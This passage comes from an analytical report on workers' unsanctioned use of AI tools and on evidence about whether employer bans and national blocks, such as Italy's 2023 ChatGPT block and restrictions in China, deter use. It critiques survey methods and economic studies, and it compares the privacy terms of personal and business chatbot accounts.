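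| 1Password, 2025 | 1Password, which sells software for securing sign-ins | 5,200 desk workers in six countries, over a third of them IT or security staff | Using AI applications their company had not bought or approved | 27% |
| Lenovo, December 2025 to January 2026 | Lenovo, which sells computers and a security service | 6,000 employees of organisations with at least 1,000 staff, in 12 countries | Using AI outside the IT department's oversight | A fifth to a third |
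| PagerDuty, April 2026 | Wakefield Research for PagerDuty, which sells operations software | Office workers who had used AI for work, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, in four countries | Using AI tools at work that they believed company policy did not allow | 66% |
| MIT NANDA, 2025 | MIT's NANDA project | People at 52 organisations | Regular use of personal AI tools for work | Over 90% of companies |

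### Why the rates differ

Gillespie and colleagues asked people how often they had used AI at work in ways that broke policies or guidelines. Among workers who use AI at work, 44% had done so, with 13% answering "rarely" and 31% at least sometimes. When the 27% of workers who never use AI at work are included, about 32% of all workers had ever done so, and about 23% had done so more than rarely, which is close to 1Password's 27%.

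In the same study, 48% of workers who use AI had put company information such as sales or customer data into a public AI tool, but 14% had done so only rarely. Similarly, 61% had avoided revealing their AI use, but 19% had done so only rarely. More workers had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed (56%) than said they had broken a policy (44%), so uncertainty about the rules seems to be at least as common as defiance of them.

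Breaking a policy is also different from using an unapproved tool. In 1Password's survey, 27% had used unapproved AI applications, but 37% of those whose company had an AI policy said they followed it only "most of the time". 1Password concludes that over a third of respondents knowingly disregard policy when it suits them. This reading is harsh, because someone who once forgot to remove a customer's name from a prompt could give the same answer.

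Lenovo's measure is broader still. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* describes it as AI use "outside the influence and governance of the IT function", which could include a tool a manager approved without telling IT. According to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, 22% of the AI users in the survey said their employer provided no AI tools, so many of those using AI outside IT's oversight may have had nothing else to use. The 70% in Lenovo's headline appears to be the share of employees who use AI every week, and Lenovo's estimate of use beyond IT oversight is at most half that.

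The mix of workers surveyed also affects the results. PagerDuty surveyed only office staff at large companies, and found more rule-breaking at companies with at least 1,500 employees (72%) than at smaller ones (60%). Gillespie and colleagues included manual workers, and almost a quarter of the workers in their study were self-employed or owned a business, most of whom have no employer whose policy they could break.

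### Why 90% of companies is not 90% of workers

DNV's figure that workers at over 90% of companies regularly use personal AI tools comes from MIT NANDA. Other outlets misreported it as a share of workers, as in Allwork.Space's *90% Of Workers Are Now Using Chatbots* (2025). MIT NANDA made this mistake easy by adding that almost everyone used a language model in some form for work. Elsewhere in its report, it puts the share of knowledge workers who use AI tools personally at over 40%.

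A company counts towards the 90% if even one respondent there uses a personal tool. Fortune (2025) describes the research as including a survey of 350 employees. If they were spread evenly over the 52 organisations, there would be about seven at each. Let p be the share of workers who regularly use personal AI tools. The chance that at least one of seven does so is

1 − (1 − p)^7

which reaches 90% when p is only 0.28. So the finding is compatible with a rate among workers of 28%, almost the same as 1Password's. The true rate could be much higher. It would have to be somewhat higher if colleagues tend to behave alike, because users would then cluster at some companies and leave others with none.

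MIT NANDA calls some of its figures only "directionally accurate" and warns that its sample of 52 organisations may not represent the market. It also doesn't separate companies that banned personal tools from those that had no rule, so its data can't support DNV's inference that bans lead employees to hide their AI use.

### Secret use of banned tools

PagerDuty's survey got a similar headline. *'Intentionally hide using AI'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that two thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned AI tools. That figure, 66%, applies only to those who have used AI for work, although PagerDuty's own title leaves this out. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026), a post on PagerDuty's blog, applies the figure to all office professionals in one place and to AI users in another.

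These workers believed that company policy did not allow what they did, but some may have been wrong, so "banned" is also too strong a word. In the same survey, 87% of office workers said their company's leaders trusted employees to work out for themselves which AI tools were best.

Employers apparently knew about some of this use. Of those who broke the rules as they understood them, 53% reported receiving informal feedback and 48% reported formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. These figures imply that almost a third of AI-using office workers at large companies (48% of 66%) have faced formal consequences for unauthorised AI use, which is hard to believe. Some respondents may have counted a warning sent to all staff, or answered carelessly. If they overstated the punishment, they may also have overstated the rule-breaking.

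In a separate PagerDuty question, 39% of respondents said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk being told they can't. This supports one part of the backfire view, that people are less willing to ask for permission when they might be refused. But the question measured a preference rather than behavior, and most respondents did not share that preference.

Workers' reasons for hiding AI use also weaken the link between bans and hidden use. A third of AI users said they might hide their use to avoid scrutiny from managers, while 30% mentioned restrictive policies or the judgement of coworkers, and 29% said they would not hide it. Lifting a ban would do little to reassure someone who fears that a manager will think less of AI-assisted work.

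### How far to trust the answers

Gillespie and colleagues warn that their figures may be too low because people may understate their rule-breaking even in an anonymous survey. 1Password thinks its figure for unapproved software is an undercount because many employees don't think of services they open in a browser, such as Grammarly or Perplexity, as applications.

Employees probably under-report AI use more at some workplaces than at others, which biases comparisons between them. In the crowd-work experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, telling workers not to use AI reduced how often they admitted using it far more than how often they used it. If employees react in the same way, surveys miss more AI use at companies with a ban and make bans look more effective than they are. The effect may be weaker when an outside researcher asks, since that researcher didn't make the rule.

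Other problems push the figures up. Gillespie and colleagues recruited respondents through Dynata's online survey panels, and Wakefield Research invited PagerDuty's respondents by email. People who answer online surveys are probably more comfortable with software than their colleagues, and so more likely to use AI. Gillespie's sample also had too many university graduates in the emerging economies. Only 1% of Lenovo's respondents said they never use AI for work, compared with 27% of Gillespie's workers a year earlier. Growth in AI use and Lenovo's focus on large employers explain some of that difference, but it is large enough to raise doubts about whether the samples are representative.

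Some panel members also click through a survey without reading it. On a five-point scale from "never" to "very often", a person who answers at random has an 80% chance of choosing an answer that counts as breaking policy. Gillespie and colleagues removed respondents who finished too quickly or failed attention checks, which should have caught many of these people. PagerDuty gives a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points for its full sample, but this covers only random sampling error, not careless answers or an unrepresentative panel.

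The Danish survey published in 2026 had a more carefully recruited sample and gives a better estimate of how many people use chatbots, but it did not measure rule-breaking.

Companies that sell security or management software benefit from alarming figures, but their influence shows more in the headlines than in the data. The lowest rate in the table comes from a security company, and the vendors' reports include details that undercut their titles. KPMG helped to fund the Melbourne study, but the university team designed it and analysed the results independently.

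### Network data

Network records capture what people do, so they avoid the faulty memories and embarrassment that can distort survey answers. But they don't always show whether the use was allowed. Netskope, for example, found that 47% of AI users in its data had used personal accounts, but an employer with no AI policy may find that acceptable. Someone who pastes a patient's record into the company's own chatbot may be breaking a rule without using a personal account.

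Surveys usually count people who have ever done something, while network records count how often it happens, so the same behaviour can look either very common or quite rare. Netskope reported 223 data policy violations a month out of 18,000 prompts, or about 1.2%. That sounds far less worrying than Gillespie's finding that 48% of AI users had put company information into a public tool.

Both findings can be true. If each prompt has a 1.2% chance of containing something it shouldn't, a person who sends about 50 prompts has slightly less than a 50% chance of having done so at least once. Many users reach 50 prompts within weeks. This calculation reconciles the findings only roughly, because some people break the rules repeatedly while others never do, and Netskope probably missed many violations. The rate per prompt is more useful for estimating harm, because a survey that counts everyone who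 has ever uploaded a company document treats one upload in two years the same as one every morning.

The biggest gap in network data is AI use on personal devices. Half of the office workers in PagerDuty's survey had used one to complete work tasks with AI, and 1Password's (2025) North American press release gives a similar figure of 43%. Surveys can cover this use, so the two methods work best together. If use falls in the network records but not in an anonymous survey of the same staff, the likely explanation is displacement to personal devices.

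### Unsanctioned use with and without a ban

Despite these problems, the surveys strongly suggest that unsanctioned use is common. Even the cautious estimate from Gillespie's data, which excludes people who rarely broke a policy, is more than a fifth of all workers. Showing that bans cause this use would require comparing workplaces with and without them.

Gillespie and colleagues come closest to answering this question. They asked workers whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI, and compared how many in each group admitted to behaviour such as breaking AI policies or uploading sensitive information to public tools. The last column of the table is an estimate based on their figures and the assumption that AI users are spread across the four groups in the same proportions as workers in general.

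| Policy on generative AI | Share of workers | AI users who admitted such behaviour | Share of everyone who admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 6% | 67% | 9% |
| Policy guiding use | 41% | 56% | 51% |
| No policy | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Don't know | 19% | 38% | 16% |

Bans were too rare to be the main cause of the rule-breaking in this survey. Only about one in eleven of the people who admitted it worked under a ban, while about four in ten had no policy or did not know of one. Even if bans caused the whole difference between the 67% rate among AI users under a ban and the 33% rate among those with no policy, the overall rate without bans would have been about 43% instead of 45%.

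Bans could still make matters worse where they exist. The rate under a ban is twice the rate with no policy, and Gillespie and colleagues think this suggests that outright bans may be ineffective. But the rate under a ban is high partly by definition, because asking ChatGPT to tidy up an email violates a ban on generative AI but breaks no rule at a company that has none. Comparing uploads of customer data would be fairer, since they can happen under any policy, but the study doesn't report them separately for each group.

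The percentages also cover only people who use AI, so they leave out anyone who obeyed a ban by giving it up. For example, at a hypothetical company with 100 employees and no AI policy, 70 people might use AI and 33% of them, or 23 people, might admit to risky behaviour. If a second company of the same size bans AI, 30 people might keep using it and 67% of them, or 20 people, might admit to risky behaviour. The rate is twice as high at the second company, but fewer people admit to risky behaviour. With these percentages, a ban reduces that number whenever it stops more than about half of the users.

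In the study, 14% of workers who never use AI at work said that one reason was that AI tools were not approved or allowed. They make up about 4% of all workers, while 6% of all workers reported a ban. Some of the 4% were probably waiting for approval at companies without a ban, so these figures can't show what share of workers facing a ban were deterred by it. They do suggest that the number of people who avoid AI because of the rules is not trivial compared with the number who face a ban.

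Employers with bans also differ from others in ways that could affect the result. They may handle more confidential data, or they may have imposed the ban because staff were already leaking it, as Samsung's device division did after leaks elsewhere in the company. Workers in emerging economies use AI more and are more likely to report that their organisation has AI governance policies. Frequent users are much more likely to have used AI inappropriately, so heavier use could explain some of the gap between workplaces with and without policies.

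Many workers don't know what their employer's policy is. In 1Password's survey, 16% of ordinary employees thought their company had no policy on generative AI and another 11% did not know, compared with 6% and 1% of IT and security staff. An employee who has received a warning for using ChatGPT will certainly know about the ban, while a colleague who has never tried it may report that there is no policy. This difference in awareness would raise the rate of rule-breaking among people who report a ban, even if the ban didn't change anyone's behavior.

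Gillespie and colleagues warn against inferring causes from their data, and this applies to the figure on bans too. Among AI users, 56% of those with a guiding policy admitted such behaviour, compared with 33% of those with no policy. If the policies caused these differences, guidance would be harmful as well. Few people would conclude that employers should avoid giving guidance, and Gillespie and colleagues recommend more of it.

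### What would answer the causal question

A large employer could ban AI tools at a randomly chosen half of its offices and measure AI use at all of them before and after. The other offices would show how use was changing anyway. Suppose that 40% of staff in both groups use AI at first, and that six months later 35% use it where there is a ban and 50% where there isn't. The ban's effect is then 15 percentage points, although use at the offices with the ban fell by only 5. If each person uses AI equally often, the deterred share is 15/50, or 0.3, and the break-even ratio is about 1.4.

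To count people who hide their AI use, an employer could use the *randomised response* method. Each employee privately tosses a coin before answering whether they used AI for work last month. Those who get heads say yes regardless, and those who get tails tell the truth, so a yes does not show that an employee used AI. If 65% say yes, the coin accounts for 50 percentage points, and the remaining 15 come from the half who answered truthfully. The estimated rate of AI use is therefore 15/50, or 30%. The coin makes the estimate less precise, so the method needs many respondents.

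To answer the question, researchers would have to measure use at each group of offices and also find out which tools and accounts people used and what they entered into them.

Few employers will agree to such an experiment, but many have lifted their bans. Researchers could follow the same employees before and after their employer lifts a ban and compare them with employees whose ban stays in place. This would control for lasting differences between companies, such as how sensitive their data is. But an employer may lift a ban when it buys an approved tool, which would make the two effects hard to separate.

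As a first step, existing data may be enough to estimate roughly how many people bans deter. Gillespie and colleagues asked workers how often they use AI and what policy their employer has. Researchers could compare the share who never use it under a ban with the share who never use it where there is no policy, within the same country and occupation. The Danish researchers have compared AI use in this way across employers, with non-users included, but they did not ask which accounts people used. Including that question in a similar survey would cost little.

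## What happens when countries or providers block AI tools

Country-level blocks let researchers compare places where an AI tool is available with places where it is not, a comparison few employers would agree to set up across their own offices. For four weeks in 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy while people in France, Austria and Spain could still use it. Several groups of economists have compared Italy with countries that kept access. Other researchers have studied countries such as China, where OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT.

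### The Italian block of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI paused ChatGPT after discovering a flaw that had let some users see other people's chat history and personal information. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, concluded that the company was breaking privacy law, and on 30 March ordered it to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, under threat of a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales. OpenAI complied the next day by blocking Italian internet addresses.

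ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April after OpenAI met the regulator's conditions (Chan, 2023). OpenAI had added age checks to keep out children under 13 and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The break-even ratio leaves out any benefit from such changes because it compares harm only while a restriction is in force. If the new safeguards made ChatGPT safer, the block could have reduced harm overall even if every Italian user had got around it for four weeks.

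*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) explains why Italy's block makes a good natural experiment. The block came without warning, so nobody had time to prepare. The Garante acted to protect privacy rather than in response to anything in the Italian economy, so there is no obvious other reason why Italian workers would have changed their habits that week.

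The studies compare the change in output in Italy with the change in other countries over the same days, a method called *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that without the block, output in Italy would have changed by the same amount as in the other countries.

### Did programmers produce less?

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, had results before the block ended. They compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. Their preferred measure of output was whether a programmer published a *release*, a finished version of software for others to download.

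Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, about 2.4% published a release on an average day. On the first Monday and Tuesday of the block, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, in Italy relative to the other countries. There was no significant difference over the next three working days.

This is the source of the claim that the block halved Italian programmers' output, but the claim rests on very few releases. Around 960 of the Italian programmers listed an organisation. At 2.4% a day, they would have published on about 46 occasions in two days, so a fall of half means about 23 fewer. Three broader measures of their activity showed no significant change, and programmers who listed no organisation showed none on any of the four measures. If a researcher runs eight independent tests where there is no real effect, the chance that at least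 one will look significant at the usual 5% level is

1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 0.34

The eight tests here overlap, so the true figure is somewhat different, but luck is a serious possibility.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers over 36,000 programmers, adds Spain to the comparison countries, and analyzes the first four working days of the block together. Its main results no longer include releases as a separate measure. They cover whether a programmer did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, and what share of the programmer's suggested changes other people's projects accepted.

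On these measures, the block had no significant effect on programmers as a whole. Experienced programmers, whose accounts dated from before 2017, closed fewer *issues* (reports of bugs and requests for changes) but otherwise worked much as before. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to do some productive work in the first two working days, and projects accepted more of their changes.

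Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving these programmers code with faults they could not recognise, though the researchers concede that it may only have distracted them. The rise in accepted changes remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests run, but the rise in output was borderline at best. Less experienced programmers seem to have spent more hours on GitHub during the block, which may explain some of the extra output.

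In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same block. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it ended. They measured productivity by counting new projects, saved changes to code and suggested changes. Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% during the block and recovered afterwards. It fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Users in Italy also took up fewer new programming languages, although that result was only marginally significant.

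Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall in productivity in the four days they studied. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to judge software development, which goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. But the short period can't fully explain why the results differ, because Bonabi and colleagues found that productivity was 8.7% lower in the first week alone, which includes those four days.

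The two teams used different comparison countries and different definitions of a newcomer. Bonabi and colleagues also counted every contribution, while Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure in their 2024 paper records only whether a programmer contributed on a given day. If programmers without ChatGPT stayed active but did less each day, only the count would show the drop. But Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they count contributions too, so the disagreement remains.

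### From output to use

Even if economists agreed on what happened to output, they could not work out from it the share of use that the block deterred. Suppose half of Italian programmers used ChatGPT and it made them 20% more productive. If all those users had stopped, total output would have fallen by about 9.1%, so a fall of 6.4% would mean the block stopped about 70% of use. If every programmer had used ChatGPT, with the same benefit, a fall of 6.4% would mean the block stopped only about 38%. The break-even ratio would be about 3.4 in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

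A finding of no effect is just as hard to interpret. Perhaps nearly everyone found a way around the block, or perhaps everyone stopped using ChatGPT and managed well. The tool was only four months old when the block began, and programmers still knew how to work without it.

People may also have switched to another AI tool. GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant, remained available in Italy. To see whether programmers turned to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it did not. If many programmers had switched, productivity should have fallen less in the supported languages. It fell by 5.2% in those and by 8.5% in the others. Bonabi and colleagues treat these figures as similar and conclude that there was no substantial switch. The estimates are too imprecise to tell apart, but switching would produce a difference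 in this direction, so some programmers quite possibly did switch to Copilot.

The teams even disagree about which other chatbots Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had reached Italy. Bonabi and colleagues appear to be right about Bard, which did not launch in the European Union until that July. But their list of general chatbots omits Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was well known enough that Samsung named it in its ban that spring. In all of these studies, a programmer who switched from ChatGPT to Bing would have looked like someone who had stopped using AI or had got around the block.

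### Searches for ways around the block

News coverage of the block often mentioned a surge of interest in virtual private networks (VPNs), services that can hide which country a user is in. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured this in both papers by comparing Google searches for VPNs in Italy with those in other EU countries. On the first working day of the block, Italian interest was 52 points higher than the comparison predicted, on a 0-to-100 scale of relative search interest. The gap then narrowed, and its average over the working week was 21 points.

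They also looked at Tor, a network that conceals its users' identity and location. In Italy, use of its publicly listed relays hardly changed, but use of its unlisted ones, which are harder for websites to recognise, rose by about 9%.

According to Silicon Scotland's *VPN downloads in Italy skyrocket by 400% after ChatGPT block*, Italians installed the ten leading VPN apps about 4,200 times a day in March. Installations were 121% above that level on the day OpenAI announced the block, 404% above it on 1 April, 359% on 2 April and 270% on 3 April. These figures come from a company that sells VPNs. The increases add up to just under 50,000 extra installations in four days, a small number in a country of about 59 million people.

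Search and installation figures don't measure how many people kept using ChatGPT. Someone may search for VPNs five times and then decide not to get one, while someone who already had a VPN would appear in neither figure. Silicon Scotland notes that an account first registered in Italy might not work even with a VPN, so some people who installed one may still have had no access. The figures show that the block made tens of thousands of people consider getting around it, but not whether it deterred 20% of users or 80%.

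Bonabi and colleagues likewise had no data on which programmers used a VPN. They argue that VPN use can't have mattered much, because their results for the first week, when they expected few people to have a VPN, resemble those for the whole block. But interest in VPNs peaked that week. If people got around the block from the start, the first week doesn't show the block's effect without VPN use, and both estimates understate what ChatGPT was worth to the people who lost it.

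In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky take the quick recovery in releases as a sign that programmers had got around the block. In the later paper, they call their evidence for this tentative and note that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, which may have confined the use of these tools mostly to private devices and homes.

### Financial analysts used less AI

The most direct evidence that the Italian block stopped people from using AI comes from a study of financial analysts, who write reports on companies and forecast their earnings. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of AI-generated text in the analysts' work. They compared analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same company, so that news about the company would affect both.

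AI use by the analysts in Italy fell during the block. They also issued fewer forecasts than their foreign colleagues, and the effects were larger among those whose earlier reports looked more AI-generated. One would expect this pattern if those analysts had relied on ChatGPT and the block took it away.

Like the studies of crowd workers and peer reviewers, this one examines finished text, so it could also detect an analyst who kept using ChatGPT at home. But it would miss someone who used ChatGPT only to make sense of a company's accounts, and it would count text from another chatbot as AI use.

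Bertomeu and colleagues had suggested in their earlier paper why analysts might respond differently from programmers. Many people who write open-source code work for themselves or for small firms and can install what they like. Employees of larger companies may not be allowed to run a VPN on the office network, and some would not want one because it can slow their connection. An analyst at a bank would have had to both get around OpenAI's block and break the bank's rules. If this is right, a national block deters people most where employers already control the network and could have blocked ChatGPT themselves.

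The block lasted only four weeks, and people widely expected ChatGPT to come back, though nobody knew when, so some analysts may have waited. A permanent block would have given them more reason to look for an alternative, so by its sixth month it might have deterred a smaller share of use than this one did.

### The cost of four weeks without ChatGPT

The analysts' forecasts also became less accurate during the block. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares widened, which usually means investors are less sure what a share is worth. These are the kind of losses b stands for in the formula for lost benefits, and they fell partly on investors who may never have used ChatGPT.

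Bertomeu and colleagues (2023) ranked companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist with. They estimate that the more exposed Italian companies lost around 9% of their stock market value during the block, relative to less exposed ones.

A 9% fall is far too large to reflect only the loss of a chatbot for one month. A company whose shares cost 15 times its annual profit earns about 0.6% of its market value in a month, so even losing all of that month's profit would not justify the fall. Investors may have feared that Italy would regulate AI strictly for years. The exposed companies' share prices did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits that explanation but would also fit an unrelated problem in the Italian technology sector. To guard against this, Bertomeu and colleagues compared the companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. They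 found no significant change in the value of the Italian stock market as a whole.

### Scientists in countries without access

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and at first it required users to have both an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country. China's government also restricts access. If these blocks worked, scientists in these countries should have used ChatGPT much less than scientists elsewhere.

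*Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested this with *preprints*, papers that scientists post online before a journal has reviewed them. The study used about 106,000 from arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, and 234,000 from bioRxiv and medRxiv, which cover biology and medicine. The preprints went back to 2019, well before ChatGPT was released.

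To detect ChatGPT use, the researchers took thousands of abstracts from before its release and had ChatGPT polish each one. They then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate", but the classifier could use any feature of the wording. Four standard statistical methods each estimated the probability that ChatGPT had edited an abstract, and the classifier flagged the abstract if the average was above 50%. In tests, it was more accurate than two popular commercial detectors, including on 70 published papers whose authors had declared that they used AI. It was also about as accurate for abstracts from countries without access to ChatGPT as for the rest, which matters because some detectors wrongly flag the work of people who write English as a second language.

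Bao and colleagues estimated that by August 2023, 22% of preprints from China had used ChatGPT, compared with 11% from countries where it was available. The librarian Gary Price (2025) noted in *Where There's a Will There's a Way*, on a library news site, that the work later appeared in the journal *Quantitative Science Studies* with the same main estimates.

Chinese scientists could have been using some other chatbot, so Bao and colleagues examined a "clean" period, from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to 5 February 2023, when ChatGPT was the only major chatbot open to the public. Their "full" period continues to March 2024. The table gives the difference between countries without and with access, in percentage points. A positive number means the classifier flagged more preprints from countries without access. The first column covers the time before ChatGPT, when nearly everything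 the classifier flagged must have been a mistake.

| Preprints | Before ChatGPT | Clean period | Full period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | +0.3 | 0.0 | +7.9 |
| arXiv | −1.7 | −2.1 (not significant) | +2.2 |

The estimates for the two later periods adjust for a preprint's field and the month it appeared, while the first column is a simple difference.

The clean period is weak evidence about whether the blocks worked, because there was hardly any use to restrict. In biology and medicine, the classifier flagged only slightly more preprints in that period than it had flagged by mistake before ChatGPT existed. Scientists must have largely finished many of the papers they posted in January 2023 before they had heard of ChatGPT. Bao and colleagues see the period as further evidence against the blocks because use was not significantly lower where ChatGPT was unavailable, but the results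 would have been almost the same whether the blocks worked perfectly or did nothing.

On arXiv, countries without access had a lower rate in the clean period, but most of that gap existed before ChatGPT, when the classifier made more mistakes on preprints from countries with access. The clean period therefore offers little evidence on whether the block worked.

The full period has much more data but is harder to interpret with certainty. Its last seven months come after 31 August 2023, when Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public in China. Chinese scientists could then legally use a chatbot to polish an abstract, and the classifier might not have distinguished this from use of a blocked one. The August figures are more useful because they predate the release, and by then use in China was already about twice as high as in countries with access.

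### Would Chinese scientists have used it even more?

The more likely reason for a difference this large is that people who have to publish in a foreign language benefit most from a tool that corrects their English, not that the block made scientists want ChatGPT. Over 80% of the preprints from countries without access came from China, so the study largely compares Chinese scientists with scientists elsewhere, including Britain and the United States.

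The share of use that the block deterred depends on how common use would have been without it. After correcting for the classifier's likely errors, about 20% of Chinese preprints that August involved ChatGPT use. If 25% would have involved it without a block, the block deterred a fifth of use. If 40% would have, it deterred half, although use was still far higher than in countries without a block.

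To address this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. In the clean period, use did not differ significantly between countries with and without access. In the full period, use was 2.2 percentage points higher in the countries without access. They conclude that there is no evidence that use would have been higher without the blocks.

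This comparison is better, and it makes a deterred share of 0.8 or 0.9 hard to believe, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. Chinese and South Korean scientists may differ in how well they write English, how much pressure they face to publish, and how quickly they take up new software. A difference of a few percentage points in demand would be enough to hide the effect of a block that stopped a tenth or a fifth of use.

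Polishing an abstract is also among the uses a block is least likely to stop. It takes a few minutes, a scientist needs it only a few times a year, and one colleague with access can do it for the whole team. Someone who would put up with inconvenience to improve a paper might not do so to draft an email. Bao and colleagues mention research on digital piracy, in which restrictions made copying hard enough to put off casual users but not committed ones. Their classifier covered only abstracts, so it could not detect a loss of casual use. Bao and colleagues also warn that scientists may be more motivated or better at finding workarounds than people in other jobs.

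In July 2024, OpenAI tried to close gaps in the blocks by cutting off Chinese developers from its programming interface, which lets other companies' software use its models. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* describes the interface as a back door that developers had used even though the Chinese government had long blocked the ChatGPT app. Bao and colleagues' data end four months before the cut-off, so they cover a period when the block was looser than it is now. Demand has continued despite the tighter rules, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a commercial market of unofficial resellers that serve people in restricted countries.

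The scientists seem to have gained fairly little. Biology and medicine preprints that used ChatGPT ranked about two percentiles higher for views and downloads, but Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in citations or in the standing of the journals that published them. A scientist deterred by the block may have lost little recognition, though perhaps a good deal of time.

### Blocking one chatbot among many

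When people in Italy lost access to ChatGPT in 2023, they had few other chatbots to turn to. By contrast, people affected by the blocks of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek that began in 2025 can choose from several tools of similar or better quality. Most people who obey these blocks will probably keep using AI, so the blocks should do little to reduce total use.

Blocking DeepSeek can reduce harm if a government worries about where it stores data and the people who stop using it move to a chatbot the government considers safer. These people also lose little by switching, as happened at the Australian infrastructure organisations that blocked DeepSeek.

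Italy's data protection authority also acted against DeepSeek in early 2025. Semrush's *Top Websites* (2026) ranked deepseek.com seventh among the AI websites that Italians visited most in April 2026, with an estimated 3.4 million visits, compared with 94.7 million for ChatGPT's site. DeepSeek still had a considerable Italian audience more than a year after the intervention, but these figures don't show how large it would have been otherwise. The estimate may also miss visitors who hid their location.

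A comparison like the ones for ChatGPT would need Italian visits to DeepSeek before and after the order, the same figures for a country that took no action, and visits to rival chatbots to see where people went. Surfshark, another VPN seller, searched news reports and providers' lists of supported countries to compile a list of countries where leading chatbots are unavailable. The list could help researchers choose countries to compare, but it doesn't measure what people there do.

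### Blocking a kind of chatbot

Some restrictions apply to a purpose or an age group instead of a brand, such as limits on therapy chatbots or on companion chatbots for minors. Displacement is especially hard to detect in these cases because a general chatbot can do much the same thing. Someone who loses access to a therapy app can describe the same problems to ChatGPT, and that conversation won't appear in data on therapy apps.

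Suppose a companion app closes the accounts of 100 teenagers. Sixty of them start confiding in a general chatbot, 15 move to a companion app that doesn't check ages, and 25 stop. The first app would record all 100 as gone. If the other 75 talk to their new chatbots as much as before, the deterred share is 0.25 and the break-even ratio is about 1.3. Similarly, a fall in visits to adult websites that check ages would overstate deterrence if some visitors had moved to sites that don't.

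The 75 remaining teenagers may or may not be worse off, depending on where they went. A general chatbot might be more likely than the companion app to suggest talking to an adult, while the app that ignores age rules may have weaker safeguards of every kind. An average over all 75 could make the restriction look successful even if it put the 15 in more danger. To find out who is worse off, researchers would have to follow the same teenagers from one app to the next, which the companies can't do with their own records alone.

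## Whether the use that remains is more dangerous

A restriction that stops little use backfires only if it makes the remaining use more harmful. An employee who can no longer use a chatbot at work might use the same chatbot through a personal account, install an agent without permission, or buy access from an unofficial reseller. The risks of these alternatives differ so much that a single ratio of h_r to h_p for all unsanctioned use would mean little.

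### Personal and business accounts

When someone moves from an employer's ChatGPT account to a personal one, the main change is how OpenAI treats their data. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, the company can train on conversations from the Free, Plus and Pro plans unless the user opts out, so paying for a personal subscription doesn't change the default. Opting out covers only new conversations, so it doesn't protect a contract the user pasted in earlier.

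Anthropic's terms for Claude are similar. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes training on personal accounts as something users can choose to allow, while MPG One's blog post *Does Anthropic train on your data?* describes it as the default. Both can be true if the setting is on until the user changes it.

| Account | Training on what people enter | How long the provider keeps chats |
|---|---|---|
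| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them |
| ChatGPT Business | Not by default | Until the user deletes them |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Not by default | Until the user deletes them, or for a period the employer sets (at least 90 days) |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, if the user allows it | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off |
| Claude Enterprise | Not by default | For a period the employer can set (at least 30 days) |

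Business accounts are clearly better than personal ones at keeping chats out of training, but they don't always store chats for less time. Chats from a Claude user who has turned training off may be deleted sooner than those from a company on ChatGPT Business, where chats stay until someone deletes them.

Even deleted data may be kept. OpenAI normally removes deleted files within 30 days, unless security or legal obligations require it to keep them longer. In 2025 a court order required it to preserve deleted chats, according to *How Long Does ChatGPT Remember My Data?*, a post on its user forum. The order covered personal accounts and the Team plan for smaller organisations, but not Enterprise, so for a time deleted chats were no better protected on a small firm's Team plan than on its employees' personal accounts.

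The larger difference between workplace and personal accounts is the employer's control over the chats. In May 2026 OpenAI changed its terms so that a workspace's administrators can view, export and delete any user's conversations, according to *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. When an employee leaves, the chats stay in the workspace under the employer's retention policy. If the chats are on a personal account, the employee keeps them, along with any client files they contain, and the employer can't delete them.

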